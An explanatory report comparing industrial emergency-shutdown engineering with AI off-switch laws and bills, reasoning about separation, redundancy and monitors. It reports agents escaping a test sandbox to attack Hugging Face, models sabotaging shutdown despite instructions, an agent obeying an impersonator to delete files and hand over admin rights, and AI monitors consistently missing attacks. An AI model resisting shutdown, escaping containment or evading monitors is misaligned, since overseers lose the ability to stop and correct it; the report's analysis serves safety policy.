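# What industrial emergency shutdown practice implies for AI off-switch mandates

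## What does shutdown mean in a plant and in an AI system?

An emergency shutdown system is equipment that brings an industrial process to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors depend on such systems, and engineers have spent decades learning how to build them and how far to trust them. An off-switch mandate is a law, bill or binding rule that requires that an AI system can be stopped, or that lets someone order it stopped. These mandates are new and still rare. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) found binding stop requirements in only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed. The mandates borrow their wording from machinery. The EU's AI Act refers to a "stop" button, a Korean statute to an "emergency shutdown", and a bill that reached Congress in July 2026 has "kill switch" in its title. Whether the engineering also applies to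 AI depends on what a shutdown consists of in a plant and what there is to shut down in an AI system.

### A reactor that overheats

Many chemical reactions are exothermic, meaning they give off heat. A plant that runs one in a closed vessel has to remove the heat as fast as the reaction makes it. If it falls behind, the temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and produces heat even faster. This is called thermal runaway. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the rule of thumb that the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. Cooling cannot keep pace because the heat it removes rises only linearly with temperature. If a vessel at 175 °C with cooling water at 20 °C warms by 20 degrees, the reaction makes about four times as much heat, but the cooling removes only about 13 per cent more.

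Cooling system failure is the most common cause of runaway reactions, according to JRC, the European Commission's research centre. On 19 December 2007, operators at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, were making their 175th batch of a gasoline additive when they reported a cooling problem. About ten minutes later the reactor burst. The explosion killed four employees and threw debris up to a mile. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2009) found that T2's recipe contained a second, unwanted reaction that also produced heat and began above 390 °F (199 °C), slightly hotter than the normal running temperature.

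Now imagine a reactor with T2's threshold and T2's ten minutes, but with all the protections a careful designer would fit. It runs at 175 °C, and a pump feeds in one of the raw materials over several hours. (The other temperatures below are illustrative.)

The plant's ordinary automation, the basic process control system, continuously compares the measured temperature with the desired 175 °C and adjusts the cooling valve. HSE's guidance on control systems notes that companies install it mainly for economic reasons. The system may itself be what has gone wrong. If a blockage cuts off the water, the controller opens the valve fully, but the temperature keeps rising.

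At 185 °C an alarm sounds. The operator has to notice it, work out what it means and respond correctly, perhaps by switching to a reserve water supply. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system the operator will fail to do so about one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms and training may reduce that to one in a hundred. Perez recounts that at DuPont's La Porte plant in 2014, control room operators misread several alarms, and a release of methyl mercaptan killed four workers.

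At 190 °C the safety instrumented system acts. It consists of the sensors, logic and final devices that carry out automatic shutdown, and it is separate from ordinary control. It has its own temperature sensors, often three, of which two must agree, so that one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. A logic unit, which may be just a set of relays, compares the readings with a fixed limit called the set point. When the temperature crosses the set point, the unit closes a valve on the feed line and opens another to release an inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. It needs no approval, but someone usually has to reset it afterward because HSE advises against trips that reset themselves.

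The valves and their drives are often the least reliable part of the chain. Designers therefore prefer a feed valve that air pressure or an electrical signal holds open against a spring, so that the valve closes if the air or signal fails. Plant engineers call this fail-safe default "de-energise to trip". The inhibitor is harder to make fail-safe because adding it to the vessel takes positive action, and both the inhibitor and whatever drives it in must be available at that moment.

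A trip is meant to bring the plant to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or contained and which the plant can hold without further action. For this reactor, that means the feed is closed and the contents have cooled and stopped reacting. Closing the feed valve alone is not enough, because the material already in the vessel keeps reacting. JRC explains that the further rise in temperature is proportional to how much material has yet to react.

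An emergency shutdown, from detection to effect, has to fit within the process safety time, which is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harm it would cause if nothing intervened. At T2, roughly ten minutes passed between the first report and the explosion. Sensor lag, valve travel and the time the inhibitor needs to mix and work all use up part of that time. If an operator spent eight minutes looking for the fault, only two would remain for the remedy.

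If the trip fails too, pressure builds until a relief valve opens or a rupture disc (a thin plate made to burst at a known pressure) gives way, and the contents escape to somewhere safe. Next come physical barriers, such as the walls around a tank that catch spilled liquid, and then emergency plans. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017), a set of training slides, reproduces the standard picture of these layers of protection. Each layer is meant to handle failures that get past the one inside it, and the layers run from the design of the process out to the emergency response of the surrounding community.

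The outer layers are only as good as the estimate of the worst case they were designed for. In November 2024 a reactor making caramel colouring exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two people. According to CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), a vent valve failed in the closed position, and the sugar in the batch began to decompose faster than the cooling could handle. The relief system, set for 75 pounds per square inch, opened, but the pressure still climbed to 237. The system would have had to be four times larger, and it was too small because the facility's staff did not know that the sugar could react in this way. The facility also had not set alarms to mark the reactor's safe operating limits, and its staff were still troubleshooting inside the building after the reactor had passed those limits.

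### How engineers count failures

A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the shutdown function, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function then fails. HSE does not let a designer claim that ordinary control fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If the imaginary reactor's control system fails at that rate and the operator mishandles one alarm in ten, the safety instrumented system faces a demand about once in 114 years. With a PFD of one in 200, it lets a runaway through to the relief valve about once in 23,000 years.

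The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several supposedly independent protections at once. A power cut, for example, could silence the alarm and stop the inhibitor pump. If such a cause exists, the 23,000-year figure is invalid.

Engineers sort required PFDs into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before. A SIL 1 function may fail once in every 10 to 100 demands, and a SIL 2 function once in every 100 to 1,000. The reactor's one in 200 falls within SIL 2.

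HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* separates dangerous failures, which may prevent a shutdown system from working when needed, from safe failures, which may cause a spurious trip, meaning a shutdown when there was no danger. A spurious trip is easy to notice, and the company loses a batch, but a dangerous failure can stay hidden for years in a valve that never has to move. Plants therefore test their shutdown systems on a schedule.

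Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission govern most of this practice. IEC 61508 covers safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry, from the first hazard analysis to later modifications. HSE's *Functional safety* treats it as the general benchmark of good practice. IEC 61511 is the version for process plants.

Nuclear reactors are a second model case. Their emergency shutdown, called a scram, rapidly inserts control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In the most common type of power reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. When a measured variable crosses its set point, breakers cut the current and the rods drop in within seconds. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps giving off heat and still needs cooling. Plants duplicate the equipment that opens the breakers, and newer designs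 run it on software. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, looked for weak points in one such digital system. They were mainly concerned about common-cause failure, because duplicate channels that run the same software can have the same faults.

### What there is to switch off in an AI system

A modern AI system is built around a trained model, which is a file containing a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it. The model does nothing while it is stored on a disk. To use it, a company loads it onto inference servers, which are computers with specialised processors that take in text, run the calculation (inference) and return more text.

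As Perez points out, a language model asked to send an email only produces a request to send it, and another program has to send it. That program is the harness, ordinary software that runs the model, executes the actions it requests and holds its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts). The model and harness together make an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as code, browsers and accounts.

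Suppose the company that owns the reactor tells an agent to order a new cooling valve. The harness sends this instruction to an inference server, along with a list of available tools. The server returns text containing a request to search a supplier's catalogue. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the record of the task and sends the whole record back. The next text contains a request to place an order, so the harness logs in to the purchasing account and places it. The loop continues until the model returns text that marks the task as finished or the harness cuts it off.

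So the harness does roughly what valves do in the plant, turning a signal into a physical or financial effect. Perez concludes that because the harness is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection. A model may produce text aimed at preventing its own shutdown, but the text has no effect until a harness executes it. That is reassuring only to the extent that the harness has narrow permissions and stays within them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test meant to keep them isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

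The parts of such a system stop separately, and each stop leaves something running or standing.

| What someone stops | What ends | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (deleting the file) | Use of that copy | Every other copy |
| Inference servers | New output from the model on those servers | The harness, with requests it has already issued |
| Harness | The agent's loop | The model, for everyone else who uses it; the harness itself, if someone restarts it elsewhere |
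| Credentials | The agent's use of one account or tool | The harness, which may retry or take another route |
| User access | New tasks from the users shut out | Weights and servers, ready for the day access returns |
| Tasks already under way | Whatever someone cancels item by item | Messages sent, payments made, records changed |

Perez adds the processors and the power supply to the list of places where a halt is possible. Cutting the power stops the local machines, but it may destroy the logs that investigators would need, and it doesn't undo anything the agent has done elsewhere. The model's developer usually controls one of these places, the business that deploys the agent controls another, and a cloud company or an electricity utility controls the rest.

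A large-scale stop at the level of user access has already happened. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and by 1 July the publicly released model was available worldwide again. It had a new filter meant to block the method the government had cited for bypassing its safeguards.

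The last row of the table most closely matches the reactor. If someone shuts down the inference servers a minute after the agent has ordered the cooling valve, the supplier still ships it, much as the material already in the vessel keeps reacting after the feed closes. It is harder to say whether an AI system has anything like the reactor's safe state.

Shutdown also has to overcome different kinds of resistance in the two systems. A chemical reaction resists being stopped only through its heat and pressure. Perez argues that a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Plant engineers have had to think about saboteurs, but never about sabotage by the process itself. They developed their practices (separate layers, fixed set points, automatic trips, valves that close when the power fails, failure rates that somebody has to demonstrate) for hazards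 that do not plan. Which of those practices still work on software that can plan?

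## What do AI off-switch laws and bills require?

An engineer specifying the trip for the overheating reactor must decide what to measure, what value triggers the trip, which valves must move and how fast, and how often the trip may fail. AI off-switch mandates specify very little of this. They mostly cover who may stop a system and on what grounds, and they leave the mechanism to the company that builds the system.

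### The laws in force

Perez surveyed statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies. He counted a stop requirement as binding if it empowers a public authority to order a halt, or requires a company to carry one out or build in the means to do so. Seven instruments qualified, and they differ widely in what they stop.

| Instrument | Who can stop it or order a stop | What stops |
|---|---|---|
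| EU AI Act | The people overseeing the system and the business using it; regulators only through the market | A high-risk system in operation, or its availability on the market |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | A system in operation |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister, after an investigation | A violation of safety duties, which may mean the service |
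| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies, after a serious incident | A system in operation, or its availability on the market |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Providers and regulators | Illegal content and, in serious cases, the service |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers and regulators | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider, by revoking a licence within 96 hours | One licensee's use, if it has disabled the labelling of AI-made content |

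Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean law provide for stopping a system while it runs. The other thirty-three instruments include the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies promise to delay or withhold development or release in some circumstances, but Perez found no commitment in their policies to build models that someone can interrupt.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include some AI used in employment and education. Providers must supply these systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that allows them to "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, and Perez found no other instrument that does.

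Article 26(5) places a separate duty on the deployer, the business that uses the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator. The provider writes those instructions, and as Perez points out, the Act gives the deployer no independent means of discovering the risk. Regulators can have a system withdrawn or recalled, but they cannot press the stop button themselves. The European Commission can require the same for a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

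Neither article applies yet. An amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Korea's provision has a clearer trigger. Under Article 60 of the older Framework Act, the head of any central government agency may require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister may only recommend that companies adopt a shutdown function, so a company could be ordered to use one that it was never required to build. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't require one either. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

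### California's two attempts

California nearly adopted a much more specific rule. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training run, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and modified. Developers would also have had to write down in advance the conditions under which they would shut down, taking into account the risk that doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too.

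California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53, which became law the following year, has no shutdown requirement. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, much as a plant alarm alerts operators without shutting down equipment. These incidents include cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a competent authority within 24 hours. Perez notes that the law neither directs the recipient to act on the report nor ensures that it has the power to intervene.

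### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced it on 23 July. It would amend the Homeland Security Act and put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge.

The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Its duties apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

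These thresholds spare small companies, but they also leave out some powerful systems. A model that its developer keeps in-house is not covered, because it is not offered to anyone. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so on a literal reading its developer would have no duty to be able to stop it until the following January at the earliest. DHS could avoid the delay by treating successive models as one technology.

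A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- terminate user access;
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not explain how the last of these differs from the first. Together they act on the inference servers and user access, but not on a harness that a customer runs on its own machines, the credentials the harness holds or the tasks already under way.

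DHS would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk. The mild ones include slowing inference, reducing the computing power available to the system and disabling a single capability. The severe ones are suspension and shutdown. Another option is to move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill would not require it to adopt any of these measures.

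The power to order a stop depends on a "covered incident". The term means any of the following, if it happens outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
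- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorisation.

Only the second item requires actual harm, but it is far from clear that anyone could reliably detect the other three. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it.

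Once DHS determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, it may order the company to take proportionate action, including any of the four stops. The company must preserve the weights and telemetry (the system's operating records), notify users where practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. DHS then verifies that the company has done so by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

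The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but its petition does not suspend the order. In this respect the bill resembles a trip, because the system stops before anyone contests the decision. If DHS does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

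The emergency order is less like a trip in its timing, because DHS can issue it only after an incident has occurred. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the power more broadly in a statement published in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), writing that the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, credible risk is a ground for the optional graduated measures but not for the emergency order. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary act earlier, by suspending or restricting a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

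H.R. 9917 also sets no time within which inference must stop, no limit on how often the switch may fail and no required testing interval. Any reactor trip would have all three. DHS could set these figures by rule, much as industrial regulators rely on technical standards for them, but the bill does not tell DHS to consider them. The timetable is also awkward because the binding rule is due 90 days after enactment, while DHS has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a system down.

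The missing test interval matters more because, under a clause on compliance, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown function could therefore be broken for a year without penalty if the company fixed it within 30 days of noticing. Plants rely on scheduled tests to catch such faults.

Many businesses that use AI seem to lack a tested off-switch. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company, which found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Most such businesses would fall below the bill's thresholds.

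### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Lieu's office cited two recent incidents as reasons for the bill: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the government's use of export law against Anthropic's models in June. Drafting began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, and the disclosure came on 21 July.

The attack probably would not have been a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) cites the exclusion for structured testing and OpenAI's account of the attack, which described an internal evaluation that prompts models to "pursue advanced exploitation". DHS could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped onto the open internet, which is not the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But the exclusion also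 covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase.

The bill also might not cover the model involved. Broadband Breakfast, citing the newspaper Roll Call, reports that the agents used a model OpenAI had not released, and the bill's duties apply only to systems that a company offers to others. Lieu's office instead blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026. That model would have had no revenue from the previous year to meet the $500 million test.

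If DHS had overcome both obstacles, the agents' behaviour would have fit the loss-of-control category fairly well, but an order might still have achieved nothing. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, DHS would not have known which company to send the order to.

A sensible reason to exclude tests is that testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and would otherwise have to report their successes as incidents. Limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would serve that purpose while still requiring reports of attacks on outside companies.

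### Leaving the switch to the company

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch and let the company decide when to use it. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy thought this was the only idea with a chance in the near term.

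On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, did so. According to Anews, Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical applications. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* adds that Kennedy conceded his bill was imperfect but considered it necessary.

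Careful drafting can largely address Paul's objection to the scope. Under the thresholds in H.R. 9917, few makers of prescription software would have to build their own switch. But if their software runs on a covered model, it stops when the model stops. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt dependent workflows overnight. The backup provision in H.R. 9917 is therefore important, but DHS would be free to leave it out.

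Letting the company decide has advantages, because it can usually see what its system is doing before a government department can, and nobody has to write a legal definition of an incident. But the company loses revenue by stopping. Perez criticises existing laws, including Article 26(5) of the EU Act, for the same arrangement, in which the regulated party judges whether it has crossed the threshold for intervention.

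The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would address some of what H.R. 9917 leaves out. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards and guidelines for AI agents. According to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), these would cover tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and letting people grant and revoke their access. Because access depends on credentials, an organisation could shut out an agent without help from the company that runs the model, though guidelines would not require it to.

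### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these bills. In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, four months after its introduction. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 15 September, according to ITPro. Nine days later, Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House.

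The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Lieu wants H.R. 9917 to pass in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress. In September, Kennedy told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably during the lame duck too.

The election improved the prospects for a new attempt. Democrats won both chambers, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). House Democrats also elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto. Before the election, Giella reports, President Trump said he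 would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost.

Republican support is possible, since both H.R. 9917 and the Stop Rogue AI Act have sponsors from each party. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists mandatory kill switches among ideas with emerging bipartisan support, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The parties also haven't agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that some lawmakers wanted to require a kill switch, but that Congress had no clear consensus on which proposals would be in final legislation.

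## Must the off-switch be separate from the system it stops?

Plants keep the safety instrumented system separate from ordinary control because one fault could otherwise cause a hazard and disable the protection against it. If the sensor that feeds the reactor's control system sticks at its target of 175 °C, the controller leaves the cooling valve alone while the vessel heats up. A trip that used the same sensor would never act. An AI off-switch faces the same problem, because people will need it most when the model or the harness is no longer doing what its operator intended.

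### Separation, redundancy and diversity

Separation means the shutdown system shares no parts with the system whose failure it guards against. Redundancy means fitting several of the same part, such as the three temperature sensors on the imaginary reactor. Diversity means doing the same job in more than one way, such as backing up a temperature sensor with a pressure sensor.

Redundancy protects against parts that fail at random. It does little against a design mistake or bad maintenance, which can affect every copy of the part. Shorthill and colleagues explain that diversity helps in those cases because it removes the features the copies share. Diversity is harder to achieve in software than it looks, though. They cite work by Knight and Leveson indicating that independently developed programs do not necessarily fail independently.

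Two layers become much more likely to fail together if even a small share of their failures has a common cause. If each layer fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01). If 5 per cent of each layer's failures instead come from a cause that disables both, that cause defeats the pair in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of demands. The remaining failures coincide in 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.00009, of demands. The total is 0.00059, roughly once in 1,700 demands, and the shared cause accounts for 85 per cent of it.

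A third layer that could fail from the same cause would improve the figure only to about once in 2,000. Cutting the shared failures from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, without adding a layer, would improve it to about once in 5,000.

### Two breakers at Salem

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had redundancy without enough diversity. The power that held up Unit 1's control rods ran through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods. On 25 February 1983, during startup, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a valid trip signal. Neither breaker opened, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later.

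The manual trip worked because it also used a second device. The automatic signal went only to each breaker's undervoltage attachment, which follows the fail-safe principle by opening the breaker when the attachment loses voltage. That attachment had stuck in both breakers. The manual signal also went to each breaker's shunt trip, a separate mechanism that needs power to open the breaker.

Single breakers had already failed in a similar way twice at Salem and also at four other plants. Only one breaker failed each time, so the reactors could still trip automatically. Westinghouse had recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication in 1974, and NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the Salem failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. Both breakers had also failed three days earlier, but an operator had tripped the reactor at almost the same moment, and a later NRC analysis notes that the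 investigation at the time did not reveal the failure.

The agency's staff were already working on a rule about "anticipated transients without scram", meaning expected disturbances in which the automatic shutdown fails. In *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*, Minogue (1983) submitted a paper in which staff argued that existing trip systems might cope with random, independent failures but were vulnerable to common-cause ones. Expected disturbances occurred about ten times a year. At that rate, two layers with the failure figures calculated above would fail together about once in 170 years at each reactor, instead of once in 1,000.

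The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, which followed in 1984, requires every pressurised-water reactor to have backup equipment that automatically starts the emergency feedwater and stops the turbine. This equipment must be diverse from the trip system and independent of it all the way from the sensor output to the final device. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second, diverse scram system. Salem's Westinghouse reactors do not, although the staff proposed a second system for them after the failures. Westinghouse plants instead had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip, and all plants had to test their diverse trip features separately.

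The guidance asked for diversity "to the extent reasonable and practicable", which left unclear how different the backup had to be. The NRC had to deal with a dispute over whether the main and backup systems in boiling-water reactors could use the same type of trip unit. One participant raised a more basic objection at a meeting to review the agency's Salem report, asking, according to the NRC's record, how a diverse scram system would fix a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. The question was fair, since the same people might neglect both systems.

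### Seven places to stop an AI system

Operators can intervene at more points in an AI agent than in a reactor, but no single intervention stops everything. The speeds below are rough estimates that assume someone has prepared the stop and has the authority to use it.

| Site | Who holds it | What it stops | How fast | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own compliance | The developer, through training; the operator, through instructions | The agent's next steps, if the model complies | One model response | Everything, since the same weights produce the misbehaviour and the response to the order |
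| Harness | Usually the customer | The agent's loop | Seconds | Its machine, and sometimes permissions that let the agent change it |
| Credentials | The customer and the services that issued them | Actions through those accounts | Seconds, or hours if a service rarely rechecks them | The customer's login system |
| Inference servers | The developer or a company that hosts the model | New output for everyone who uses those servers | Seconds to minutes | Little, unless the agent works inside the company that runs them |
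| Cloud account | The customer that rents it and the cloud company | Everything in the account, often including the harness | Minutes | Administrator passwords, and often the logs |
| Network connections | The customer or cloud company | Traffic over the blocked routes | Seconds | Network settings, if the agent has administrator rights |
| Facility power | The data centre operator or the electricity utility | Every machine on the circuit | Seconds, or much longer if backup power takes over | Almost nothing |

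Stops lower in the table generally share less with the agent, but they are less precise and interrupt other people's work. The exact overlap depends on what the agent can reach. An agent that only orders valves has no reason to touch its harness, but one that writes code for its own developer might have permission to change the harness, the monitoring or the server settings.

A company may also overlook a connection. Perez notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Blocking their internet access might not have closed that channel.

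Some commercial products already stop agents through their credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for accounts whose access the product controls, but the stop would not help if the agent had found a password elsewhere.

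### Why an instruction to the model is not a layer

The simplest off-switch is an instruction telling the model to stop when asked. It provides no separation, because the malfunctioning model has to follow the instruction itself. A plant would have the same problem if it relied on a controller's own logic to detect that the controller had failed.

Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. Models can also obey too readily. In another case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his orders to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrator privileges.

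Training a model to accept shutdown is still worthwhile, because it should reduce how often anyone needs the other layers. But a designer should not multiply the training's failure rate by those of the other layers as if the failures were independent. A model that obeys 99 out of 100 stop orders in ordinary tests may obey far fewer once it is already acting against its operator's intentions, which is when stopping it matters most.

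When safety engineers can't vouch for a component, they usually add a guard, a separate component that they can vouch for and that checks the first one's behaviour during operation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, found no mention of such diversity or defence in depth in the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

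### Monitors with the same blind spots

The monitors that AI companies now use are often AI models themselves. According to Axios, OpenAI has one that reads its agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and alerts staff to apparent danger. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI.

A monitor can run on a separate server under a separate account and still lack diversity. If it comes from the same model as the agent, or a close relative, it has probably learned from much the same data and may misjudge the same actions. A monitor that reads the chain of thought also relies on text that the agent produced. The reactor rule allows a similar overlap, since it requires diversity only from the sensor output onward. Unlike a temperature sensor, though, an agent can write a misleading explanation.

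Anthropic's tests of its monitoring, reported in a risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, show that a monitor can keep missing the same attacks. Across ten trials with 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring caught eight every time and never caught 20. Even a monitor that caught only a random quarter of attacks in each trial would have missed only about two of the 40 in all ten trials. The misses were therefore not random, so running the same monitor again adds redundancy but little protection.

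The test does not show why the monitoring missed those 20 attacks, or whether a model from another developer would have caught them. Companies could find out by running several developers' models on the same attacks and counting the misses they share. People can also provide diversity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

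### Is separation inside one company enough?

If one company controls every part of the off-switch, the parts still depend on the same administrators and on-call staff, and the company has financial reasons to keep the system running. Salem's two breakers had the same weakness because they depended on one maintenance programme. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran both the agents and the test meant to contain them, and the victim had to stop the agents. An off-switch controlled by an outside company would at least not depend on the developer noticing its own mistake.

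Most commercial deployments already involve several companies. A developer may run the model, a cloud company may host the harness and a customer may hold the credentials. Dividing control this way adds protection only if one of them can end the danger alone, as either breaker could at Salem. If each company independently fails to act once in 100 times, a stop that needs all three will fail about once in 34 times, while a stop that needs only one of them will fail once in a million.

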